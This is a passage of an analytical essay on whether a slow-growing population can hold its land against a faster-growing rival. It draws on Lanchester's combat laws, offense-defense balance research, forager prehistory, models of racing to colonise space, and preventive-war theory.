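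Greg based the prediction on ethnic prejudice. He described the Irish as careless and squalid and the Scots as frugal and disciplined, and he believed the Saxons would also keep most of the country's intellect. Elsewhere in the essay he ranked races and treated the deaths of colonised peoples as the natural result of meeting a superior race. *Natural selection fails with Man* (2009), which reprints the essay, calls Greg the father of social Darwinism.

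The arithmetic doesn't depend on race. If a generation lasts 30 years, Greg's Celts outgrow his Saxons by only about 0.45% a year. If both groups kept the land they started with, each Saxon would end up with five times as much as each Celt. In Greg's version each has 25 times as much, so the Saxons must also have gained property. Market selection could produce this if the Saxons saved slightly more than the Celts and neither group's wages mattered much. But if work produced 70% of income and everyone earned the same wage, the Saxons would receive only about 37% of total income while owning five-sixths of the property.

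Greg's reasoning supports only the claim that a minority can stay rich for centuries if it saves, passes on its property and lives under a government that protects it. Such wealth doesn't prove merit, and Greg himself complained in the same essay that success in civilised societies often came from good fortune rather than natural ability.

His assumption that power would stay with property is much weaker. Darwin gave more weight to numbers. In a passage that *Natural selection fails with Man* quotes, he says a nation's rise depends on growth in its population as well as on how many able people it has.

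Ireland, the country Greg had in mind, did not follow his prediction. Its population had been falling since the famine of the 1840s. Landlords of mostly English and Scottish descent owned much of its land because earlier governments had confiscated it from Catholics, so their wealth was poor evidence that thrift brings wealth. In the 1880s most Irish male householders gained the vote, and Irish members sometimes held the balance between the two main parties in the British Parliament. Over the next few decades, Parliament lent tenants the money to buy their farms. The landlords received payment, but by the time most of Ireland became independent in 1922, they had lost most of their land and their political control.

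## Judging whether a smaller population can defend what it holds

Parliament could buy out the Irish landlords without a war because landlords and tenants lived under the same government. If Slow has its own state, its safety depends on how much fighting strength Fast's extra members add and on how much harder attacking is than defending.

### How numbers become fighting strength

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main results. Let S and F now stand for the number of soldiers in each army. Each of Slow's soldiers disables u enemies a day, and each of Fast's disables v. If every soldier can aim at an enemy, then

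dS/dt = −vF and dF/dt = −uS.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that uS² − vF² stays constant during the battle. If it starts above zero, only Fast's army can be wiped out, so Slow wins. This is Lanchester's square law, in which an army's strength is the effectiveness of its soldiers times the square of their number. If Fast outnumbers Slow three to one, Slow's soldiers must be nine times as effective to match Fast's army.

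Numbers matter less in hand-to-hand combat, where each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. The linear law then applies: uS − vF stays the same, and Slow's soldiers need to be only three times as effective.

The laws also give different losses for the winner. Suppose 30,000 of Fast's soldiers attack 10,000 of Slow's, all equally effective, and fight until one side has nobody left. Under the linear law, Fast loses 10,000 soldiers. Under the square law, it loses only about 1,700, and if it sends 100,000 soldiers, it loses about 500. Where the square law holds, Fast loses fewer soldiers in conquering Slow as Fast grows.

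Slow should therefore avoid an open battle in which all of Fast's soldiers can shoot at once. MacKay shows that splitting an attacking army into N equal groups and fighting them one after another divides the army's strength by N. At odds of three to one, Slow would need to split the attackers into nine groups, each a third the size of its own army. A mountain pass or a narrow strait might help. Slow's soldiers could also hide and spread out, which forces the enemy to fire blindly over a larger area.

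Real battles fit neither law well. Bracken proposed a more flexible version of the equations, but MacKay reports that researchers who fitted it to different battles got very different results. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay cites, implies that an army's strength rises with its numbers raised to the power of about 0.7. If Slow were outnumbered three to one, its soldiers would then need to be only about 2.2 times as effective as its rival's. MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

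*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic equations also leave out reinforcements. If Fast had 100 million members and grew 1% a year, it would add a million people every year, so a long war would favour it more than a single battle would.

### How long a defensive advantage lasts

Lanchester's equations treat both sides alike, but defenders usually have an advantage because they can fight from behind cover. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measure this advantage as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If this ratio, k, is 3, Fast needs more than three times Slow's military strength to win.

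Suppose that military strength is proportional to population and that the two populations start level. After t years Fast is e^(gt) times as strong as Slow, where g is the growth gap. Slow's protection runs out when e^(gt) = k, or

t = ln k/g.

| Defensive advantage k | 0.1% growth gap | 1% growth gap | 2% growth gap | Fast doubles every ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,100 years | 110 years | 55 years | 16 days |
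| 10 | 2,300 years | 230 years | 120 years | 33 days |
| 100 | 4,600 years | 460 years | 230 years | 66 days |
| 1,000 | 6,900 years | 690 years | 350 years | 100 days |

At a 1% growth gap, making Slow's advantage k ten times as large protects it for another 230 years. A fixed advantage of any size protects Slow only temporarily if Fast keeps growing. The protection is permanent only if Fast's total resources stay below k times Slow's. If k is 3 and Slow has 10 million members, Fast would have to stop growing before it reached 30 million. If Fast had room for 100 million, Slow would need a k above 10.

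If military strength depends on income rather than population, owning land may limit Fast's advantage enough for Slow to defend itself. In the earlier example, where each population owned half of the land and workers received 70% of total income, Slow's share of income could never fall below 15%, however large Fast became. Fast's income could then never exceed 5.7 times Slow's, so a k of 6 would protect Slow indefinitely. But this requires Slow to let Fast's members work its land, where they would soon be the majority, and defending the border would not protect Slow from people already living inside it.

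If Slow closed its border, Fast's income would have no such limit, but it would grow more slowly than Fast's population because each worker would have less land. With the same figures, a k of 3 would last about 160 years instead of 110.

Slow could also spend a larger share of its income on defence. Suppose Fast is ten times as rich and spends 5% of its income on forces that could attack Slow. To stay safe, Slow would have to spend about 17% of its income if k were 3, but only 0.5% if k were 100. At 17%, much of what Slow's people gained by having small families would go to defence.

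*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst at an intermediate balance, where deterrence is expensive and the wars that still happen are large. A modest defensive advantage could therefore leave the slow-growing population safe for a century but much poorer.

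Even if Fast could win, it might decide that Slow's land was not worth the losses. Under the linear law, the number of soldiers Fast would lose doesn't fall as it grows, so this deterrent can protect Slow beyond the date in the table. But crowding makes land more valuable. In the earlier example, rents more than tripled as Fast grew to 100 million, so by then Fast might accept losses it would have refused at 20 million.

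### When a larger army can't use its numbers

The formula treats k as a constant. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that k changes with the size of the forces. In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, but only a limited number can usefully fight at each one.

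In their example, the border has ten points, at most one unit of troops can fight at each, and the attacker needs more than a two-to-one advantage at a point to break through. If both armies have two units, the defender has 0.2 of a unit at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a unit at each and gets 1.2 units through. If both armies have five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, so nothing gets through. Growth in both armies therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

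Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both armies grow, but their model has an even more important implication when only one does. Once Slow has five units, Fast can't break through however large its army is, because it can't fit more than one unit at any point. But if Slow has only two units, Fast could break through at one point with half a unit, a quarter of Slow's total strength.

A short border that Slow can fill with troops is therefore worth much more than a long one it can only patrol. The old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength also refers to a single point on the front, so a country can be in danger before its rival has three times as many soldiers overall.

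Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along its border with Germany but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. In 1940 German forces invaded through Belgium and Luxembourg. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the French defence would have done noticeably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

The invasion model's main weakness as a guide for Slow is that it covers only one round of fighting. If Fast could attack repeatedly, each wave would destroy some of Slow's troops, and Slow would need reserves to replace them. If Fast lost two soldiers for each one Slow lost and both sides kept fighting, total numbers would matter again and k would fall back to 2. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change their results about growing armies, but they had not examined this in depth.

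In computer security, too, a system contains a limited number of unknown flaws, and an attacker can use only the ones the defender hasn't found. If Slow has repaired nine flaws out of ten, Fast can use at most one, even with a hundred times as many people searching. This works only while Slow finds flaws faster than new software adds them.

Missiles are an exception, because extra numbers keep helping the attacker. Suppose Slow has 20 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying the missile it targets. If Fast fires ten missiles, Slow can send two interceptors against each, and on average 0.4 missiles get through. If Fast fires 20, Slow has only one interceptor for each, and an average of four get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the damage by ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with enough interceptors to stop everything, because the interceptors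 would get in one another's way. Even if Fast could not cross Slow's land border, it could still bombard the country behind it.

### Foragers who kept their land and foragers who lost it

Assadi gives the hunter-gatherers of remote islands, possibly including the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean, as an example of groups whose defensive advantage was strong enough to let them ignore their competitors. Farmers were displacing foragers on the continents, but for a long time they lacked the ships to reach the most isolated islands, so even small populations there were safe from them.

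That protection ended when ships improved. After Britain founded a penal settlement on the Andaman Islands in 1858, the Great Andamanese, one group of peoples there, fell from several thousand to a few dozen in about a century, largely because of diseases the newcomers brought. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging, but the sea would no longer keep outsiders away. Their way of life now depends on India, which has a far larger population, continuing to forbid outsiders to approach.

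Ancient DNA shows that foragers in Europe fared very differently from region to region as farming spread. Farmers with roots in Anatolia, in modern Turkey, began spreading through Europe about 8,500 years ago. When farming reached Britain and Denmark around 6,000 years ago, the farmers' ancestry replaced almost all of the local foragers' ancestry. In central Europe, the two populations mixed little at first, but forager ancestry then increased among the farmers over many centuries, so foragers must have survived nearby. In the eastern Baltic, people kept hunting and fishing for thousands of years with hardly any farmer ancestry.

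Geneticists reported in 2025 that people in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse still had about half their ancestry from foragers up to 3,000 years after that share had fallen in most of Europe. Much of their farmer ancestry seems to have come from women who joined them. The wetlands had plenty of fish and game, but the land was poor for crops, so farmers had less reason to take it. Foragers and farmers may have lasted side by side because they lived off different resources, like the fishing and farming peoples in the model of competition.

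Farmers could have almost entirely replaced the foragers' ancestry without killing or expelling them. If 5,000 foragers had married into a farming population of 95,000, and everyone had equally large families, the foragers would have supplied only 5% of later ancestry even if none had died early. DNA alone can't easily show whether a small group was killed, died of disease or was absorbed into a larger one, but the foragers' way of life disappeared in each case.

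The example is also an imperfect guide to Slow's prospects. Farming was the better technology, and foragers lived in small, scattered bands with no state to organise a common defence, whereas Slow has 10 million members and the same weapons as Fast. The history does suggest that land a rival can't reach or doesn't want protects a population better than skill in battle, and that a new technology can quickly remove that protection.

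### Distance as a defence in space

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that the farther away a target is, the less military strength a country can use against it, although he thought aircraft and missiles had weakened this effect. Some writers expect this effect to return on a much larger scale if civilisations spread through space.

In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that have each settled a whole galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, and both sides have invented everything useful to invent. Attackers have three main weapons.

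A powerful laser gives no warning, because no sign of it could arrive before the beam does. But the attackers would see each target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a planet or a star, because they can predict its path, but they would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course. A velocity change of 1 km per second in an unknown direction could put the habitat 17 light years from its expected position by the time the beam arrived, if nothing else affected its path.

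Defenders could see the launch of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light more than 250,000 years before the missile arrived. The missile could steer towards a moving target, but a small push from a nearby laser would make it miss and would take far less energy than the launch. Invasion ships would be even easier to stop, because they would have to brake for thousands of years where the defenders could see them.

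Wiblin concludes that an attacker would probably spend more on such a war than it could gain. But he doesn't give a value for k, and he starts with two civilisations of similar size, so his analysis can't show how large Fast would have to be to defeat Slow.

The defenders must also prepare. Wiblin says they should leave fixed targets such as planets and live in billions of habitats that move at random. Slow might find this hard to accept, especially if its members shared Mill's love of wild landscapes. Like Schmookler's tribes, Slow might have to give up much of its way of life to defend it.

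Most of the advantage comes from distance, so a defender close to its attacker would have much less of it. If Slow and Fast lived around stars ten light years apart, an attacker's information would be only 20 years out of date when its beam arrived. The habitat that had changed its speed by 1 km per second would be within about four times the Earth-Sun distance of its expected position. The defender would have just over a year's warning of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light.

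Closer to Earth, the attacker may have the advantage instead. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space between present-day states favours the side that seizes the initiative. Kleitz thinks states would have to defend themselves by counterattacking at once rather than by fortifying what they have. If he is right, a smaller population can't count on space to protect it from a larger one in the same solar system.

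The physics is also uncertain. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's argument, reasonably objects that a laser beam would spread out too much on the way. An infrared beam from a mirror 1,000 km wide would be tens of millions of kilometres across when it reached the other galaxy, and far too weak to destroy a planet. Attackers would need a much larger mirror or array of mirrors, so correcting this error would strengthen Millidge's conclusion. Defenders have little to fear if a civilisation can't project destructive force between galaxies, and a blog post, *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), points out that its companion articles had simply assumed it could.

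A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects in space. The same reader raised the danger of vacuum decay, which no border could stop. Physicists have speculated that the basic state of empty space could change, and that the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger this deliberately, a group with very few resources could destroy everyone else. Fast would gain nothing by doing so, since it would die too, but each population would have to worry about every small faction within the other.

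Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may provide a complete defence. Assadi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how expansion will eventually carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Fast could then never reach Slow if Slow had a group of galaxies to itself. Expansion would not separate populations in the same group, because gravity holds the group together.

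Slow would first have to survive until the groups separated. If Fast held 1,000 galaxies within reach of Slow's single galaxy and could use all their resources in an attack, Slow would need a k above 1,000. But once every galaxy had an owner, Fast could expand only by taking someone else's territory, so its resources would no longer grow exponentially. A large enough k could then protect Slow as long as the balance of technology stayed the same.

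Assadi thinks it is unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence. He adds that even if it does, people might have to consume less now to be secure in the distant future, and they may not be willing to. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems were very hard to conquer, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely, and later trades or gifts would still depend heavily on who started with what. Slow could then be safe with a small territory, but it would have little chance of enlarging it later, so it would have a strong reason to claim what it wanted before Fast did.

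## Racing for unclaimed territory first and restraining growth later

Slow could match Fast's growth while unclaimed land remains, then return to small families once all the land is claimed. Suppose the two homelands are the same size, and the unclaimed land around them is as large as both combined and goes to whoever settles it. If Slow sends no settlers, Fast takes all of it and Slow ends up with a quarter of the total. If Slow also grows by 1% a year for the century it takes to fill the land, each side ends up with half.

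Slow would then have 27 million members, and would have to shrink by 1% a year for another century to get back to 10 million. Its women would have about 2.7 children each during the race and 1.5 afterwards. Slow would end with twice as much land per person as it started with, but it would have spent two centuries larger than it wanted to be.

The plan works only if a population that intends to restrain its growth later can expand as fast as one that doesn't, and still wants to restrain it once the territory is claimed. Most of the detailed work on these questions is about settling space, where almost everything is unclaimed.

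### Why a frontier rewards colonists who never stop

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" with useful resources, builds up an economy there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

Let R be the resources a colony has built up when it launches its seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The average number of surviving seeds is then

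G = R/(CA).

R increases with how long a colony waits before launching seeds, and A increases with how far the seeds fly. Suppose each colony at the front produced ten surviving seeds. Colonists who launched earlier, with only a tenth as many seeds, would still have one successor each, so their line would pull ahead without dying out. Colonists could keep getting ahead this way until G fell to one. After this selection, the colonists at the front are those who travel at the highest average speed at which they can still replace themselves.

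Such colonists use all their resources for the next journey. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Those who fall behind have inherited the same preferences, so they try to catch up with the front instead of building a lasting civilisation.

A population that stopped to live well would find the best oases taken. Following more slowly would not help much, since Hanson calculates that a second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would cover only about half the volume. In an email that year, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

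The model applies only if colonists have varied values, no one controls them centrally, and selection has enough generations to work. Hanson admits that he left out property rights, cooperation between colonies and slower waves of colonists with different preferences. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested to him that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. In his 1998 email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but he had no model to settle the question.

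Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) reached a conclusion much more favorable to Slow. Colonists can keep up with the front even if they occasionally leave a few settlers at oases that have fallen far behind it. Selection works only weakly against this habit because it uses so few resources. Hanson assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than it gains, so the first settlers determine what a region is like long after the front has passed. Slow could then start living by its values at one oasis while its ships raced on to the next.

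A population that wants to stay small would miss out on unclaimed territory. The settlers who stay behind also spread to deserted oases nearby, and those who start earliest get the most. A group that stayed but refused to multiply would keep only the oasis where it began.

### Shulman's patient colonists

Carl Shulman replied more directly to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like those in Carlsmith's talk, want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use resources to live well.

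The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions to do this, which adds weight. But any probe that can build copies of itself in another galaxy already needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of the storage, and that the storage would be a small part of the probe. The instructions might then slow the probe by only one part in a trillion, which would leave the Eudaimonians 0.01 light years behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

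In an infinite universe, even that handicap would eventually let faster probes surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends before a tiny handicap can build up. Shulman adds that digital probes can check their copies for errors, so few would turn into Locusts on the way.

His speed penalty is a guess, and the argument is sensitive to it. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart and race at nearly the speed of light for territory spread evenly out to 10 billion light years. Each starts closer than its rival to half of the territory. If the universe did not expand and nothing delayed any probe, the Eudaimonians would get the following shares.

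| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonians' share of territory |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 50% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
| One in a billion | 10 light years | 13% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |

Random delays make the result much less sensitive to a lag. Shulman expects collisions, radiation from exploding stars and uneven distances between stars to matter far more than the weight of the instructions. If the gap between the two arrivals at a distant galaxy typically varied by 1,000 years, the Eudaimonians would still get there first about 46% of the time with a lag of 100 years.

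Shulman also thinks the temptation to waste resources fades as the race goes on. Burning a galaxy early might speed up probes to many others, so the Eudaimonians would do it too if it increased the total they could eventually use. But whoever settles the last galaxy has nowhere left to send probes, so they gain nothing by burning it. This protects a lot of territory, because half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius.

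Hanson agreed in a comment that patient competitors who started with a large share of the frontier could end up with a large share of the resources nobody had burned, but he thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

Another commenter asked who would pay for such probes, since they bring their makers no personal benefit and simple replicators are easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would need a huge joint effort, and that few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Backers of probes that later did something useful could at least expect defence, information and perhaps some resources sent home. The same commenter worried that probes might be able to suffer, so a long race could cause more misery than the happiness it was meant to produce.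 Shulman thought that engines, fuel and shielding would leave probes little room for minds.

### How much of the prize a race uses up

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out what speed costs. If a civilisation turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, they travel at

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Using half of the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5% and using 99% gives 99.995%. The last step hardly changes the speed, but over a billion light years it brings the probes in about 5 million years earlier. Someone who cared only about arriving first would burn the extra mass.

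Sandberg nevertheless finds that a civilisation would use up very little of what it won by racing. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and the fuel needed to reach that speed could come from a region tiny compared with the space the civilisation could then settle.

He and Hanson differ mainly over the length of each journey. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably fly a million light years in one trip, so colonists stop often and selection acts over many generations. Sandberg's probes fly directly from one galaxy to another. Crossing 10 billion light years takes 100 million generations in hops of 100 light years, but only about 30 in hops of 330 million, roughly the width of the great voids between galaxies. Long journeys therefore make Shulman's plan much safer. If colonists with some restraint had 1% fewer successors per generation than their rivals, their numbers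 relative to the rivals' would fall by only a quarter after 30 generations, but after 100 million they would have disappeared.

Sandberg also finds that in an open race between two groups that start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources takes all the territory. It sends the same probes to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them faster. If each member of Slow and Fast contributed equally to a launch, then after 70 years Fast would have twice Slow's resources. It could reach every target first, leaving Slow with no new territory rather than a smaller share.

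Slow could secretly send a few very fast probes to the best targets, although Fast could do the same if it found out. Slow could also collect resources nearby before making a longer journey. In Sandberg's example, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and takes 240 years to reach a star 200 light years away. The poorer group would need 361 years if it left at once. If it first gathers fuel from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years, provided it spends more than 7 and fewer than 40 years gathering. Sandberg points out that the richer group made a mistake by leaving those stars unclaimed.

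Slow's best hope is the limit on travel speed, because once both sides can reach it, Fast's extra resources no longer help it arrive earlier. Waiting for better technology can then be sensible, since over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in 10 million makes up for a 100-year delay. Without a limit, Slow would need to launch while it was still Fast's equal.

### Copying a rival's strategy

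Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption generalises Shulman's argument beyond space. It holds that each side can answer any strategy of the other with an equivalent one. By copying its rival, a group gains what Christiano calls "flexible influence", which it can later use for any purpose. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* deliberately caricatures the idea as two phases, in which a group first gains as much influence as it can and then uses it to fulfil its values.

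Wei Dai objected that influence gained later is a poor substitute if people care about when they get what they want. He also thought people would make mistakes, such as not understanding a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that people who care less about the long term start with a smaller share of long-term influence, but that this loss happens only once. Wei Dai replied that a single loss could still be a large part of everything there was to gain. Christiano accepted that people might also hand their resources to the wrong agent because it seemed a good idea at the time.

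Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, relays Christiano's earlier argument that natural selection ultimately favours patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. This is awkward for Slow, since the patient choice would be to have larger families.

Tomasik doubts that patience brings such a large advantage. Shrewd people with shorter horizons also seek power, and selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would plan as far ahead as altruists. He thinks some far-sighted altruists could stay competitive but would probably remain a minority, and he expects values to drift for social reasons even where selection is weak. So even if Slow won the race, its descendants might no longer care about restraint.

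### Where copying fails

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists ways people with good values could be at a disadvantage even if they copied everything they were willing to copy.

Locusts, colonizers that care only about spreading, might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, for any purpose, would find this absurd. Their reluctance puts them at a disadvantage if burning resources gives locusts a decisive lead, but Shulman and Sandberg both offer reasons to doubt that it does. Fast is also unlikely to act like a locust, because its members want land for their children to live on.

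People with moral principles may refuse to lie, steal or cause suffering to win. If people already lived on the frontier, Slow might refuse to drive them out while Fast did so. Good agents may also have to protect frail human beings against a rival made up only of machines. Fast doesn't have that advantage over Slow, because it has children and old people of its own.

A group that doesn't mind what its descendants believe doesn't have to spend resources keeping their values stable. This helps a good deal in a race for territory, because the frontier is far from the schools and neighbours that sustain Slow's way of life. If Fast cares only that its settlements grow, it can found them anywhere, while Slow has to wait until it has enough teachers or other trusted members to send.

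Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion, which could help either side. A prosperous population with small families, for example, might attract more people than it lost. Carlsmith suggests that agents who act without much thought may beat more careful ones, even when the hasty agents are making mistakes by their own standards. A comment on his talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which those who stopped to think would leave late.

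Carlsmith concedes that he gets to choose the rival that makes the assumption fail, which he calls "a little cheat-sy". No set of values could match every conceivable competitor at everything, but Slow only has to match Fast.

The reader of Carlsmith's talk who gave defence an 80% chance of having the advantage in space also disputes how much damage locusts would do, and puts the expected loss from leaving them alone at about 20% of the future's value. In effect, this treats the loss as total if defence fails and negligible if it holds. The estimate is a personal one and assumes that other groups claim their share in time. If Slow stayed at home while Fast settled everything else, a strong defence would protect only Slow's original territory.

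### Values that can wait and values that can't

The Eudaimonians can postpone what they want without losing much. They care about how many good lives there eventually are, so a galaxy they settle now and fill with happy people later is nearly as good as one they fill at once. The same would be true of Slow if it mainly wanted a large part of the future to follow its ideals. If it delayed for two centuries and then lived by them for 10,000 years, the delay would be only about 2% of the total time.

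But Slow limited its growth partly so that its present members could have leisure, higher incomes and more time with each child. Parents who have large families to help Slow claim territory first don't get those things back when their great-great-grandchildren have small families. Mill's wild shrubs and flowers would be lost too, because settlers would plough them up to claim the land. If these are Slow's reasons for restraint, racing is more certain than Fast to destroy what Slow wants to protect.

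The conflict is smaller if Slow can claim territory without having more people. Under the US Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could gain up to 160 acres of public land by living on it and farming it for five years. A rule like that gives the most land to the population that can send the most families. If the two populations instead sold the unclaimed land at auction, Slow could buy valleys and leave them wild, but it would have to buy early, while it was still about as rich as Fast.

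Machines could let a population claim territory without having larger families. Slow's 10 million members could stay at home, with the same leisure and the same number of children, while probes claimed distant stars for them. Shulman's argument fits this case best, because machines multiply instead of families. The probes could leave most of the stars unused if neighbours respected claims to uninhabited territory.

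### Whether growth can be switched off

Human populations can cut their birth rates quickly, as the Hutterites and many rich countries have done. But after a century of growth, Slow would have many young people, so births would outnumber deaths for some time even after families became smaller.

The people who had done best in the race would be harder to persuade to restrain their growth. Suppose a tenth of Slow's members raced so eagerly that they grew by 1.5% a year while the others grew by 1%. After a century they would make up about 15% of Slow and probably hold much of the new land. If the others then shrank by 1% a year as planned, while the eager group kept growing at 1.5% and all its children stayed in the group, it would be half of Slow within 70 years. Slow's population would fall to about 24 million and then start to rise again.

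Carlsmith describes a similar danger in competition generally. Agents who begin to value growth for its own sake may do better than those who regard it as a means, so growth tends to become the goal. This could happen to institutions as well as people. A Slow that had grown for a century would have pension schemes that relied on a growing workforce, and construction firms that depended on building new towns.

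Hanson (2003) took the most pessimistic view, that without unified control nobody can escape selection for having the most descendants in the long run. Slow can stop racing for territory without controlling the whole world, but it must control its own settlers. It should therefore keep frontier settlements under the same family-size laws it plans to apply at home later, because colonies used to governing themselves may not accept those laws afterwards.

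Probes bound for the most distant galaxies must launch with the instruction to stop already on board. Shulman suggested that probes could instead obey orders sent after them, which would let people at home change their minds. This works for nearby stars, and orders sent soon after launch would reach even the most distant galaxies, but the expansion of the universe would prevent much later ones from arriving. One commenter on Shulman's argument found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know better what they wanted. But if nobody dictates their values, the probes may keep the behavior that suited them to the race.

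Sandberg warns that bad rules could be extremely harmful once distance makes coordination impossible. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited until the universe had cooled could do far more with the same resources. He cites an estimate that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰ in value. A probe that kept burning fuel after there was nothing left to claim would therefore do enormous damage, even if it had raced perfectly until then.

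Slow also needs to decide in advance when the race will end. Once the empty land is settled, Fast may start to drain marshes, build on the sea or settle other planets. Each new frontier would give Slow the same reason to put off restraint for another century. If Slow waits until there is nothing left to compete for, its members may never have the life that the race was meant to secure. A fixed end date would be safer, although the generation alive then could cancel it.

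## Deciding whether to stop the rival's growth by force

If Slow could make Fast stop growing, it would not need to race for territory or keep enlarging its army. But to hold Fast at 10 million members, Slow would have to control Fast's families, preventing about 100,000 births a year for as long as Fast's people wanted to grow by 1%. Winning one war would not remove the need for this control, because even a war that killed half of Fast's members would set its growth back by only 69 years.

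### Attacking now or waiting to learn more

Slow's chance of winning a war is highest at the start, when the two populations are equal, but it also knows least then about whether Fast will displace it. If the argument's four premises have a 41% chance of all being true, as estimated earlier, a war begun now would have a 59% chance of being unnecessary.

Waiting costs surprisingly little at first. Suppose Slow's chance of winning equals its share of the combined population, so that it falls from 50% to 44% over 25 years. Suppose also that Slow would know by then whether the threat was real. Count Slow's survival as 1 and its defeat or displacement as 0. Attacking at once is worth 0.5. Waiting, and attacking only if the threat proves real, is worth

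0.59 + 0.41 × 0.44 = 0.77.

Attacking at once is the better choice only if Slow is already more than 89% sure of being displaced. The calculation leaves out everyone who would die in the war, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. But Slow may still be uncertain after 25 years. By then it would know a good deal about Fast's birth rate and how many of Fast's children leave, but much less about what a future majority would do with its power.

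If the rival doubled every ten days, Slow would have little time to learn. After a month, Slow's chance of winning would be 11%, and attacking at once would be better than waiting if Slow were more than 56% sure.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were unsure what would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that they faced an enemy they would rather fight than satisfy. Germany had rearmed in the time it took them to learn this.

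### When a declining population prefers war

Political scientists call an attack on a rival that is gaining strength a preventive war. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. This is true even when they want something that can't be divided, such as a holy site. Powell points out that if each side has an even chance of winning the site in a war, both would do better to toss a coin for it.

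Building on James Fearon's 1995 work, Powell argues that rational states that know each other's strength and aims can still fight, because no court forces them to keep their promises. Fast might sincerely offer Slow generous terms today, but once it was stronger, it could demand terms that favored it more, and Slow would have to agree. Slow may therefore attack even if it never expects Fast to attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later. Some German leaders reasoned partly in this way about Russia's growing army in 1914.

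This derivation shows when the fear is strong enough to cause a war. Suppose the two populations are dividing a prize worth 1 each year, such as the income from disputed land. Let d be the discount factor, so a payment next year counts d times as much as one now. The stream of payments is then worth 1/(1 − d). Slow has a chance p of winning a war this year and p′ of winning one next year, and the winner keeps the prize forever.

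If Slow fights now, it can expect p/(1 − d), minus its war costs. If it waits, the most Fast can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, Fast will not settle for less than it could get by fighting. That leaves Slow with at most p′/(1 − d), plus the war costs that Fast saves, and all of this counts only d times as much because it comes a year later. No promise that Fast would keep can then prevent a war if

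p − dp′ > (1 − d)(1 + c),

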